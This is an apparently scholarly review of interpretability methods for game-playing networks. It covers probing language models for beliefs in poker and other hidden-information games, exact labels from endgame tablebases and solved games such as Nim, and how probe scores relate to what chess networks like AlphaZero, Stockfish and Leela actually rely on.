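When there is an opponent, an exact belief about a hidden card depends on how the opponent plays as well as on the rules, so it needs a stated model of the opponent's play. Kuhn poker, in its original form, has two players and three cards (jack, queen and king). Suppose you hold the queen and the other player opens with a bet. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, a player opens with a bet three times as often with the king as with the jack, so your belief that the other player holds the king should be 0.75. Against a player who always bets, the bet is uninformative and the belief stays at 0.5.

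Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, tested for a single number rather than the full belief. They trained a small language model on over two million simulated poker hands and probed it for equity, a player's estimated chance of winning, with the opponents' cards masked. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the simulated equity, explaining about a third of its variation. This is modest evidence for a belief, because very different beliefs about the opponents' cards can give the same equity. The signal was also strongest in the early layers, where a nonlinear probe may be estimating equity from the player's own cards. By contrast, their probe for the rank of the player's own hand, which the rules determine, was about 98% accurate.

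Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three existing language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

- Repeated matrix games, where both players choose A or B at once and a table gives the payoffs. The hidden variable is the opponent's strategy or type.
- A larger Kuhn poker, with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The hidden variable is an opponent's card.
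- The Chameleon, where players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The hidden variables are the word and the chameleon's identity.

They trained linear probes on activations at the last token before the model chose its action, using the true hidden variable as the label. They also asked each model for its estimate. The probes beat the models' estimates on four of five targets. The exception was the secret word, where they compared the activations with the model's own word vectors instead of training a probe. A linear predictor given only the raw game information did almost as well as the probes on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type.

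Sobotka and colleagues call the distance between the true hidden variable and the recoverable belief the observation-belief gap. This definition combines two things, because part of the distance is simply what no observer could know. In the poker game, a perfect reasoner would have a gap too. Their comparison with Bayesian updating is a better test. If an opponent is of type z or z', and each type plays action a with a known probability, then observing a should change the log-odds between them by

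Λ = log [π_z(a) / π_z'(a)]

The arithmetic here is the same as for the guard's noises. Researchers correlated the changes in the probe's log-odds with Λ. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by turn 3 of the other two, and the changes became too small. Noise in the probe could explain some of this decline, but it still suggests that the models gradually stop combining new evidence properly, which an accuracy score alone could miss.

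### From belief to action

Sobotka and colleagues then asked whether the models act on these beliefs. Steering with the probe's weights in the matrix games moved the choice of action towards the intended one in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, and for all the models in The Chameleon, the effect was about chance. They also calculated the best response to the decoded belief, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff if the belief is right:

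a* = argmax_a Σ_a' b(a') u(a, a')

where u is the payoff and a' is the opponent's action. In about 95% of matrix games, playing a* would have earned more than the model's own play. They call this the belief-action gap.

The 95% figure exaggerates the gap because it counts tiny gains. Even a model that puts 99% of its probability on a* would gain a little by always playing a*. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal payoffs.

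The loss may not come from a failure to use beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. In their paper's sample prompt, B pays 9.6 or 7.9 and A pays 4.2 or 4.4, so choosing B requires no belief about the opponent. The models also favoured the letter A, often giving it a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response but giving B much less when B was. So the experiment shows that the models play badly despite having good information, but it doesn't isolate the step from belief to action. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions a lot without consistently raising their payoffs. With GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap largely closed in two-action games and reopened with three actions.

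Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, score every decision without using activations. Three language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games with hidden information, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. For each game, a program called CFR+ computed a strategy so close to equilibrium that a perfect opponent could gain at most 0.013% of the largest payoff from it. At each decision, the model chose an action and then, in a separate call, stated its belief about the hidden state. Kingston and colleagues compared this belief with the exact one for an equilibrium opponent, using the total variation distance:

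TVD = ½ Σ_s |b̂(s) − b(s)|

where b̂ is the stated belief. The distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that share no possible state. The models averaged between 0.250 and 0.288 without memory of earlier hands. Always stating equal probabilities would have scored about 0.35, but a player that never updated its starting belief would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23. On average, then, the models' attempts to use the evidence left them further from the exact belief than ignoring it would have.

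The models gave 39% to 53% of their probability to a best response to their own stated belief. Random choice would have achieved 36% to 38%, because these games often have only two or three legal actions. Even that small advantage should be read with caution, because some models hardly responded to the game. In 16 of 46 usable combinations of model, game and opponent, the action never changed with the state, although in six of these the equilibrium strategy didn't vary either. Where the action did change, agreement exceeded chance by 0.19 for Qwen and 0.17 for Mistral, but was 0.04 below chance for OLMo. Adding a little randomness to the models' outputs reduced the number of constant cases from 16 to five.

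Two features of the design limit what these scores show about belief and action. The belief prompt describes an opponent that can't be exploited, while the action prompt doesn't describe the opponent, so a mismatch between belief and action may come from the wording. The scoring also assumes equilibrium play, so a model would lose points for correctly judging that its opponent always bets. Kingston and colleagues plan to run Sobotka and colleagues' probes at the same decisions, which would allow a direct comparison of the exact belief, the belief decoded from the activations and the belief the model states.

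## Exact values from endgame tablebases and solved games

The rules settle the result of a game only when it ends. To label an unfinished position as won, drawn or lost, a program has to work backwards from finished games. Let v(s) be the value of position s for the player about to move, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss if both sides play perfectly. One player's gain is the other's loss, so

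v(s) = max over legal moves of −v(next position)

Minimax search applies this formula forwards from the current position. Retrograde analysis starts from the finished positions instead. For the chess ending of king and rook against king, it works like this:

1. List every legal position, with either side to move, and mark the checkmates as −1.
2. Mark as +1 every position with at least one move to a −1 position.
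3. Mark as −1 every position that has legal moves, all of which lead to +1 positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. Every position still without a mark is a draw.

The round in which a position is marked also shows how long the win takes. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, ran this computation and found 175,168 positions with the rook's side to move. The longest forced mate takes sixteen moves. The position counts match those from a separate public computation, and the maximum matches the one in Thomas Ströhlein's 1970 thesis.

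A tablebase stores the output of this computation. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) explain in *On the Road to Perfection* that an entry gives the result, the moves that achieve it and a distance. Some tables count the moves to checkmate. Others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, because chess lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without either. The best move can differ between the two distances, so a researcher who uses "distance" as a label has to say which one.

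Chess endgame tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free set. An earlier proprietary set took up more than a hundred terabytes.

Researchers have also solved some whole games, to different degrees. The proof that the first player wins at Hex is an ultra-weak solution, which gives only the value of the empty board. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures that value from the start. Checkers has had one since 2007, when Schaeffer and colleagues showed that perfect play leads to a draw. The database behind that proof covers only positions with ten pieces or fewer, although Garrido Merchán describes it as covering all 39 trillion legal positions. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position, so researchers can use it to label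 any position they pick. Nim, tic-tac-toe and small versions of Connect Four and Othello have strong solutions, and a tablebase is a strong solution for chess positions with few pieces.

### Nim and a label that the input hides

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player can take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5. Write the sizes in binary and combine them with exclusive-or (⊕), which puts a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of ones:

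011 ⊕ 100 ⊕ 101 = 010

The result, called the nim-sum, is 2. The player to move loses exactly when the nim-sum is 0, so here the player to move wins. The rule works because the empty board has a nim-sum of 0, every move from a nim-sum of 0 makes it nonzero, and from any nonzero nim-sum some move brings it back to 0. That move can be found by combining each heap with the nim-sum, which turns 3 into 1, 4 into 6 and 5 into 7. Only the first change removes counters, so the only winning move reduces the heap of 3 to 1.

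The nim-sum is an exact label that takes one line of code to compute, but you can't work it out from only part of the position. If three heaps can each hold zero to seven counters, then for any sizes of two heaps, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the third makes the position lost. Seeing two heaps therefore gives you no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication.

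This makes Nim a good subject for a probe. A linear probe on the raw heap sizes can't separate won from lost positions, for the same reason that one couldn't recover disc colours in Othello from "mine" and "whose turn". But 448 of the 511 unfinished positions on this board are wins, so a probe that always predicts "win" is right on 88% of them.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim. The agents mastered very small boards, but on larger ones their move probabilities and value estimates became no better than guesses. Zhou and Riis put the limit at fewer than ten heaps. The agents failed on larger boards partly because early self-play games are full of mistakes, so their results often mislabel the positions in them. Zhou and Riis had earlier found that even a modest rate of wrong labels can stop a network from learning whether a string of bits contains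 an odd number of ones.

An agent can also win without having learned the rule. Zhou and Riis call a player that gets the best result from the standard starting position a champion, and one that finds the best move in every legal position an expert. Their example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, say 100. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, because every later move takes a single heap and neither player can change the result. An agent that has memorised this one move is a champion. To play well from other positions, it would need to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even. A researcher who tested it only on its own games would probably conclude that it understood Nim.

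Something similar can happen in chess. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a position designed to work like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value estimate rated the winning move correctly, at a 90.3% chance of victory, and a few steps of search found it.

### Strong networks against exact tables

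Haque and colleagues tested Leela on every non-trivial chess position with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the exact result, turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss:

mistake(s, a) = 1 if −v(s_a) < v(s), and 0 otherwise

Here s_a is the position after move a. A slow win counts as correct, and so does any of several winning moves.

They compared a strong network with an early one from the same training run, first using the policy's top move and then adding a tree search of 400 simulations, each of which extends the search by one more line. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

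| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network's policy made five mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions, and search removed all five.

The strong policy's error rate was above its average on some rare kinds of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the policy made mistakes in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Its error rate was also higher at distances from mate that few positions share. This is consistent with the network having learned common cases well and rare ones badly, although Haque and colleagues did not count how often each case appeared in training.

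Search occasionally led to a worse move. In one position, the policy slightly preferred a winning pawn move, but the value estimate favoured a king move that only draws. The search followed the value estimate and chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations, then settled on the winning move after about 2,700. The policy and value outputs of one network can therefore disagree about the same position, so a claim about what the network has computed needs to specify which output it refers to.

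Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, applied the same definition of a mistake to people. They rejected engine scores as the standard because an engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result. From about 200 million online games, they took the positions with six pieces or fewer and left out the lost ones, where no move can make the result worse. This left 24.6 million decisions. They counted the legal moves and the possible mistakes in each position. Players blundered more often as the number of possible mistakes rose, and features describing a position's difficulty predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time available.

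If b of the n legal moves in a position are mistakes, a player choosing at random errs with probability b/n, so b/n is the baseline for judging a network's error rate. A 5% error rate is far better than chance where 90% of the moves are mistakes, but no better than chance where 5% are.

### Networks written by hand

Garrido Merchán asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to write every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules, with no training data. The basic part is a unit that outputs ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these compute exclusive-or for a pair of bits:

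a ⊕ b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

If both bits are 1, this gives 2 − 2 = 0. The Nim network uses this identity to compute the nim-sum of three heaps, and then the size each heap would need to reach to bring the nim-sum to 0. One unit per possible move checks whether the move reaches that size, and a large penalty rules out illegal moves. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the target sizes are 1, 6 and 7, as in the calculation above. The network has 4,323 weights and never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. So, at least on a small board, a small network can represent the rule that Zhou and Riis's agents failed to learn, and the difficulty is in training it.

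Garrido Merchán checked six networks against solvers that share no code with them, and all six gave the exact value at every reachable position. Five combine a few general rules with a table of stored exceptions, although the network for Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim in which a player may also take equal numbers from both heaps, relies almost entirely on the table.

| Game | Positions where the network moves | Stored exceptions |
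|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps | 511 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps | 63 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4×5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4×4 | 45,387 | 2,537 |

The network for king and rook against king was much weaker. It never made an illegal move and delivered 84.9% of the available mates in one, but it won only 0.57% of full games against the most damaging defence. In a separate attempt, Claude Opus 5 wrote a network of the same general type that stores the exact distance to mate for every position. That network forces mate from all 175,168 positions.

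These networks can be used to test interpretability methods because we know their mechanism as well as the correct play. In the Nim network, we know where the nim-sum first appears, so a probe should find it there and not in the input. Copying those activations from one position to another should change the move to one that the arithmetic predicts. If a method fails this test, its failure to find something in a trained network is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

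The rook network can reveal false positives because it scores each move by simple conditions and never looks further ahead, so a method that reports a multi-move plan inside it is wrong. In the small Connect Four network, general rules choose correctly in 99.3% of positions and the table handles the rest. A method tested on a random sample of positions would probably describe the rules and miss the table.

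Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. In a hand-written network, each unit usually represents one condition, and the weights that rank the conditions are powers of ten. Trained networks are much messier, so a method that works on hand-written networks may fail on them.

The exact answers can also be wrong if the program that computes them has a bug. In another of the independent attempts, a language model wrote both a rook-ending network and its solver, and neither allowed the lone king to capture an undefended rook, which is a legal move. An exhaustive check of single moves missed the bug, which appeared only when the model played out whole games. Comparing the solver with outside results, as Garrido Merchán did with the position counts, is a better safeguard than writing the same rules twice.

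### Probing for exact values

Few interpretability studies seem to use exact values as probe labels. Haque and colleagues measured Leela's moves, not its activations, and the chess probes described earlier mostly predict facts about the board or terms from an engine.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, come close to such a study, but in tic-tac-toe. They trained language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move, using labels from a full solution of the game's 5,478 positions. Before this training began, probes could already identify whose turn it was with perfect accuracy. Probe scores for strategic situations, such as "must block" or "guaranteed win", were lower and barely changed during training, even though the models' play improved a lot.

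The solution also let Nagar and Tan correct for luck. In positions with at most two legal moves, one model found a best move 83.1% of the time, but choosing legal moves at random would have found one 76.0% of the time. With five or more legal moves, the figures were 63.6% and 39.2%, so the model showed more skill where its raw score was lower.

They then built 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board's run into the other's. At layer 25 of 28, this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. This is good evidence that the information that determines the move is present late in the network, but the patch copies everything at that point, so it doesn't show that the network represents the exact value.

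A tablebase study of a chess network could start with won and drawn positions that have the same pieces. Otherwise a probe could do well by counting material, since a queen usually beats a rook. The study would also need equal numbers of wins and draws, a control probe on the raw input, and a test set that shares no positions with the training set, even as mirror images. Leela is trained to predict results, so finding the result just before the output would be unsurprising. It would be more informative to test how early the result appears, and whether a probe can still read it in won positions where the policy chooses a move that gives up the win. If it can, the error is probably in move choice rather than evaluation.

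A probe for a position's result shows that a network encodes the result, but not how the network computes it. Endgame tables can also supply labels for the intermediate steps. In *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, van Rijn and Vis (2016) solved every position with up to four pieces in a Chinese board game where animals race to the opponent's den, then compressed the two-piece tables into short decision trees. When the two animals are equally strong and neither can leap over the rivers, the game is never a draw, and the winner depends partly on whether the distance between them is odd or even. A researcher could probe for this parity separately. If the probe found nothing, the network might still be computing the same results another way.

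Exact chess labels exist only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, which are unlike most positions a chess network sees. The king becomes an attacking piece, and a single tempo often decides the game. A network may handle these positions with features that play little part in the middlegame, so endgame results may not carry over. Taking positions from real games, as Anderson and colleagues did, avoids arrangements that never occur in play, but it doesn't make the endgame resemble the middlegame. A researcher could fit a probe on positions with four to six pieces and test it on seven. If accuracy fell sharply, there would be little reason to trust the probe on a full board. Steady accuracy would give modest support for trusting it there, because beyond seven pieces it can be checked only against engine estimates.

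Leela can also consult tablebases while playing. An experimenter would have to switch this off and check whether the training games used tablebases before concluding that the network learned to match them from play alone.

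## Hand-written engine evaluation terms as stand-in labels

For chess positions with more than seven pieces, researchers have often taken labels from the engine Stockfish. Until version 12, which added a neural network, Stockfish scored positions entirely with hand-written formulas. Anyone can compute these formulas for a position with any number of pieces.

### Stockfish's written evaluation

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis, writes the old evaluation as a weighted sum:

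f(s) = Σ_i w_i c_i(s)

Here s is the position, c_i(s) is the value of term i in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and w_i is its weight. The programmers built the scale into each term, so every weight is 1 and the engine adds the terms. If material is +100, mobility is +25, king safety is −60 and every other term is 0, the total is +65, a lead of about two thirds of a pawn for the player to move.

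The main terms work like this:

- Material adds up a preset value for each piece.
- Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack.
- King safety depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on the shelter its pawns give.
- Threats gives credit for such things as undefended enemy pieces, or a pawn that can safely advance and attack something more valuable.
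- Space depends on how many safe squares the knights and bishops have on the four central files, from the second rank to the fourth.

Each term also has a middlegame value and an endgame value. The engine blends them as

c_ph = φ c_mg + (1 − φ) c_eg

where φ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much material is left.

The space term covers only twelve squares. The code always gives the same score for the same position, but the rules of chess don't make those squares more important than the ones on the fifth rank, or determine how many centipawns a safe square is worth. Playing a position out can prove a tablebase entry wrong but not a space score, because a space score doesn't predict a particular result.

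Some evidence suggests that the formulas are not especially good estimates either. Pálsson reports that Stockfish's first neural network immediately made the engine 80 points stronger on the Elo rating scale for chess players, a lead that predicts a score of about 61%. The search method stayed the same and ran slightly slower, so the gain presumably came from better judgements of positions.

### Probing AlphaZero for the terms

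McGrath and colleagues took 93 labels from Stockfish 8, covering the terms above, several others and the total score, with separate versions for each side and game phase. They also wrote 116 functions. The rules of chess determine the values of nearly all of these. One is true if the player to move can capture the enemy queen, and another is true if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Labels determined by the rules are more authoritative than Stockfish's evaluation terms, and comparing the scores of the two groups helps explain some of the results.

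The positions came from 100,000 human games. For most concepts, the researchers fitted the probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They ran every position through versions of AlphaZero's network saved at different points in a training run of a million steps, and recorded the 16,384 activations after each of its 20 layers. For every combination of concept, layer and saved version, they then fitted a separate linear probe:

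g(z) = w · z + b for a numerical concept

g(z) = σ(w · z + b) for a yes/no concept

where z is the list of activations and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1. The fit minimises

(1/N) Σ_n (g(z_n) − c_n)² + λ (Σ_i |w_i| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error over the N training positions, where c_n is the label of position n. The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit chance patterns in the training data. With a larger λ, the probe uses fewer activations.

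For numerical concepts, the score on the test positions is

r² = 1 − Σ_m (c_m − g(z_m))² / Σ_m (c_m − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average label. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes/no concepts, the researchers balanced the two answers and used s = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing also scores 0. Besides the probes on the raw input, they fitted probes to random numbers, to check that the method couldn't separate arbitrary positions.

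### What AlphaZero learned, and when

From 64,000 training steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75 by layer 10. The typical error at that level is half a standard deviation of the label, a close match for a network trained without Stockfish's formulas. The r² stayed very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. Scores for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results.

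These probes can show that a concept is available in the network, but not how it relates to the network's judgement of the position. To study that, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c is now a list of concept values computed from the board. Material began to carry weight at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000, while space came late and never counted for much. When the researchers used only the differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn for each piece.

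Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, read 100 games between each pair of successive versions from the same period without seeing these numbers. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it had a solid grasp of material, and that the main advantage of the version at 64,000 was its understanding of king safety. His account doesn't depend on any probe, so it is useful support for the order in which the terms appeared, although it is one player's opinion.

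The individual scores are harder to interpret. The simplest count of material gives 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The difference between the two players' counts is a weighted sum of the zeros and ones in AlphaZero's input, so a linear probe with no penalty could read it perfectly from the input. The penalised probes could predict it only after the network was trained, because training concentrated the difference in a small number of activations. So a gain over the raw-input control sometimes means only that the same sum now needs fewer weights, rather than that the network has worked out something that was hard to read before.

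The penalty may also explain some of the failures. The low-scoring concepts mostly involved pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suggest this is because there are more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe needs more weights to cover them.

Scores for the threats term were also fairly low, and in well-trained networks they peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. But the probes for specific threats, such as capturing a queen or giving checkmate on the next move, did well. One possible explanation is that AlphaZero detects the threats but values them differently from Stockfish.

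This explanation needs an extra assumption, because a linear probe chooses its own weights. If the network stores two kinds of threat separately, the probe can combine them in Stockfish's proportions whatever the network does with them later. The score suffers only once the network has merged them. Suppose that t₁ and t₂ are independent with equal variance, that the label is t₁ + t₂, and that the network keeps only t₁ + 3t₂. The best possible r² is then

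(1·1 + 1·3)² / [(1² + 1²)(1² + 3²)] = 16/20 = 0.8

We would expect a drop in the later layers if the network first detects the threats and then combines them into its own evaluation. The drop could also occur if the network encodes the threats nonlinearly or spreads them over many activations, which McGrath and colleagues consider possible.

### Errors that were not the probe's fault

A label based on a programmer's estimate can itself be wrong, whereas a wrong prediction of a label supplied by the rules means that the probe made a mistake or the network has a gap. McGrath and colleagues found a clear example of a wrong label among the 0.05% of test positions (about 15) where the probe on layer 10 of the fully trained network made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score.

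In 12 of these positions, the probe's score favoured White more than Stockfish's did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often without losing anything in return.

Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its formulas rarely have to evaluate a position halfway through a queen trade. AlphaZero's search has no such extension and may stop mid-exchange, so its network has to account for the pending capture. The probe probably picked up this information, and the result looked like a large error because Stockfish's formula leaves it out.

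This example was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so it wasn't selected for its result. They still expect that many prediction errors are simple failures of the probe. Repeating the test on positions with no captures pending, where Stockfish's formulas work as their programmers intended, could help separate these failures from errors caused by unfinished exchanges. Errors that remained would be harder to attribute to an unfinished exchange.

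McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of ground truth is arbitrary, since another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would give different numbers. No grandmaster's assessment matches Stockfish's formulas exactly. A fixed list of concepts also misses any that were left out, so the team separately looked for patterns in the activations without using labels.

### Whether a high score means that a concept matters

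Even with a perfect label, predicting a concept well does not show that the concept is important to the network. In chess, researchers can test its importance by removing the concept and counting how many games the program then loses. Pálsson and Björnsson did this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with Stockfish 15.1, whose neural network is small enough to train on one desktop computer.

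They chose six concepts and, for each one, trained a new network only on the training positions where the concept was absent. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions, with both sides searching to the same depth. They measured the concept's importance by how many Elo points the new network lost.

| Concept hidden in training | Score against the full network | Elo drop |
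|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last concept was deliberately pointless, and hiding it made no significant difference. The retrained networks also changed in sensible ways. The one trained without lone queens valued the queen at about half a pawn less, and the one trained without lone bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop.

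Pálsson and Björnsson then fitted linear, decision-tree and small neural network probes to the activations after the network's second layer, using a million positions from human games. Probe accuracy was nearly identical for the bishop pair and the knight pair, which would have made them look equally important, but hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo by twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

The next table compares three ways of reading the linear and neural probe results. The correlations are with the Elo drops. The errors are how far off, in Elo points, a simple prediction of each concept's drop was when the researchers fitted it to the other five.

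| Probe result used | Linear: correlation | Linear: error | Neural: correlation | Neural: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full network | 0.69 | 9.6 | 0.73 | 8.8 |
| Fall in accuracy when the concept was hidden in training | 0.83 | 5.7 | 0.92 | 3.7 |
| Gain in accuracy over an untrained network | 0.64 | 10.5 | 0.72 | 8.9 |

They conclude that the accuracy of a linear probe is an unreliable sign of importance. They recommend more complex probes and, where possible, a comparison with a network that never saw the concept. In his thesis, Pálsson calls probe results and importance "only moderately correlated".

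Accuracy alone predicts Elo drops less well than this summary suggests. Predicting each concept's Elo drop as the mean of the other five is off by 10.2 points on average, and using the linear probe's accuracy reduces that only to 9.6. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.69 is compatible with no relation. The gap between the linear probe's 0.69 and the neural probe's 0.73 is far too small to show that one is better.

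The fall in accuracy after retraining predicts importance much better, and 0.92 is significant even with six points. But this measure has limited practical use because it requires a network retrained without the concept, and a researcher who has one can have it play and count the games it loses.

The stronger evidence for neural probes comes from a separate experiment. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess board from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, while the rebuilt board showed this more and more clearly. The information must have passed through the 32 numbers, so the linear probe's decline was misleading. The neural probe followed the real trend more closely. This supports using more than one kind of probe when a network has to compress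 a lot, though a network built to compress a board is an extreme case.

The six concepts are combinations of pieces that the rules identify exactly, not Stockfish's written terms. Bad labels therefore can't explain the weak link between accuracy and importance, and there is no reason to expect a stronger link when the labels are opinions, as Stockfish's terms are. The result may not carry over to AlphaZero, whose network is much larger than Stockfish's, and McGrath and colleagues said that their probes measured only correlation. The criticism applies to readers who treat a ranking of probe scores as a ranking of what the network relies on.

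The measure of importance is imperfect too. Removing positions may mean discarding other useful examples, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. A network may also do well on positions it has never seen by generalising from similar ones, in which case the Elo drop would be small even if the network relied heavily on the concept.

### Using a term without trusting it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, use Stockfish 8's terms in a way that avoids some of these problems. They study the chess network Leela and don't train a probe to predict the terms. Instead, they decode a set of move probabilities from each layer and calculate how those moves would change a term on average:

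Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and s_m is the position after that move. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that raises the king-safety term by 20 centipawns and 30% to a move that lowers it by 50. Then Δc = 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1, so the layer's move probabilities leave king safety almost unchanged on average.

Sandmann and colleagues call the terms "human-interpretable proxies" and chose version 8 to make their results comparable with an earlier book about AlphaZero's chess. This suggests a reply to the complaint that Stockfish 8 is an outdated judge of positions. The terms serve in this calculation as fixed, human-readable functions of the position, not as answers the network ought to match. The engine's strength therefore doesn't matter, since even a weak engine can count safe squares correctly.

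I think this reply works for claims about the function itself. The finding that Leela's later layers favour moves that raise its own king-safety term could be true even if the term were a poor guide to good play.

Hand-written terms also work as labels when the test of an experiment's success doesn't depend on them. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish 8's terms to find directions in a network's activations, steered along them and counted how many chess puzzles the network solved. Steering to put less weight on the opponent's threats raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random directions had much less effect. The puzzle solutions don't come from Stockfish 8's terms, so a badly chosen term couldn't have made a useless direction look useful.

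The reply is weaker when a claim uses the term's name instead of its formula. "The later layers prefer safety" is a stronger claim than "the later layers prefer moves that raise this number". The king-safety term depends partly on how many enemy pieces attack the squares near the king, so a network that tends to exchange pieces could raise it for reasons unrelated to the king. The calculation also applies the formula right after a single move, which may be halfway through an exchange, where Stockfish's total score failed badly in the positions with a queen to capture. Sandmann and colleagues list the one-move limit among their limitations and expect the network to have features that don't correspond neatly to the terms.

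The reply fails if the claim is that a network lacks a concept or misevaluates a position. A low probe score for king safety may only mean that the network evaluates king safety differently from the formula, perhaps better. Pálsson and Björnsson note that their own earlier work found such a difference between Stockfish's neural network and its hand-written formula. To conclude that the network is missing something, we would need a reason to think the formula is right.

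A simple check would be to repeat an experiment with a second formula for the same idea, such as one from another engine. If later layers also favoured king safety under the second formula, the finding would depend less on one programmer's choices. If they didn't, it would be safer to describe the result as being about Stockfish 8's formula, not king safety in general.

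## Editing positions within the rules to test cause and effect

Suppose White has a king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, Black has a king on g8 and a rook on e8, and it is Black's turn. Moving the rook to e1 is checkmate, because the rook attacks the whole back row and White's own pawns fill the other squares around the king. If we remove the pawn on h2, the king can escape to that square, so the same move is only a check. The output of a probe for "Black can give checkmate on this move" should change from yes to no.

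The rules determine both answers and show that the edited position is legal. Only five pieces remain, so a tablebase also gives the exact result and the best moves.

An edited copy of a position is a counterfactual position, and the edit usually changes more than the researcher intends. Removing White's h2 pawn, for example, opens an escape square for the king but also reduces White's material, so a probe that responds to material might change its output for that reason. Moving the pawn to h3 opens the same square without changing the material. If the probe's output changes after each edit, the lost pawn can't explain both changes.

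### Edits that a weak network overlooks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, automated this kind of edit for Leela's policy network. To test whether the network considers later moves when choosing the next one, they needed edits whose importance is hard to see without looking ahead.

They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation. To find the hard ones, they compared the Leela network under study, which has 109 million parameters, with a much weaker Leela network that has 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network assigned a probability of at most 10% to each of the player's moves in the principal variation and the strong network assigned each at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, which favours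 puzzles where that reply is obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

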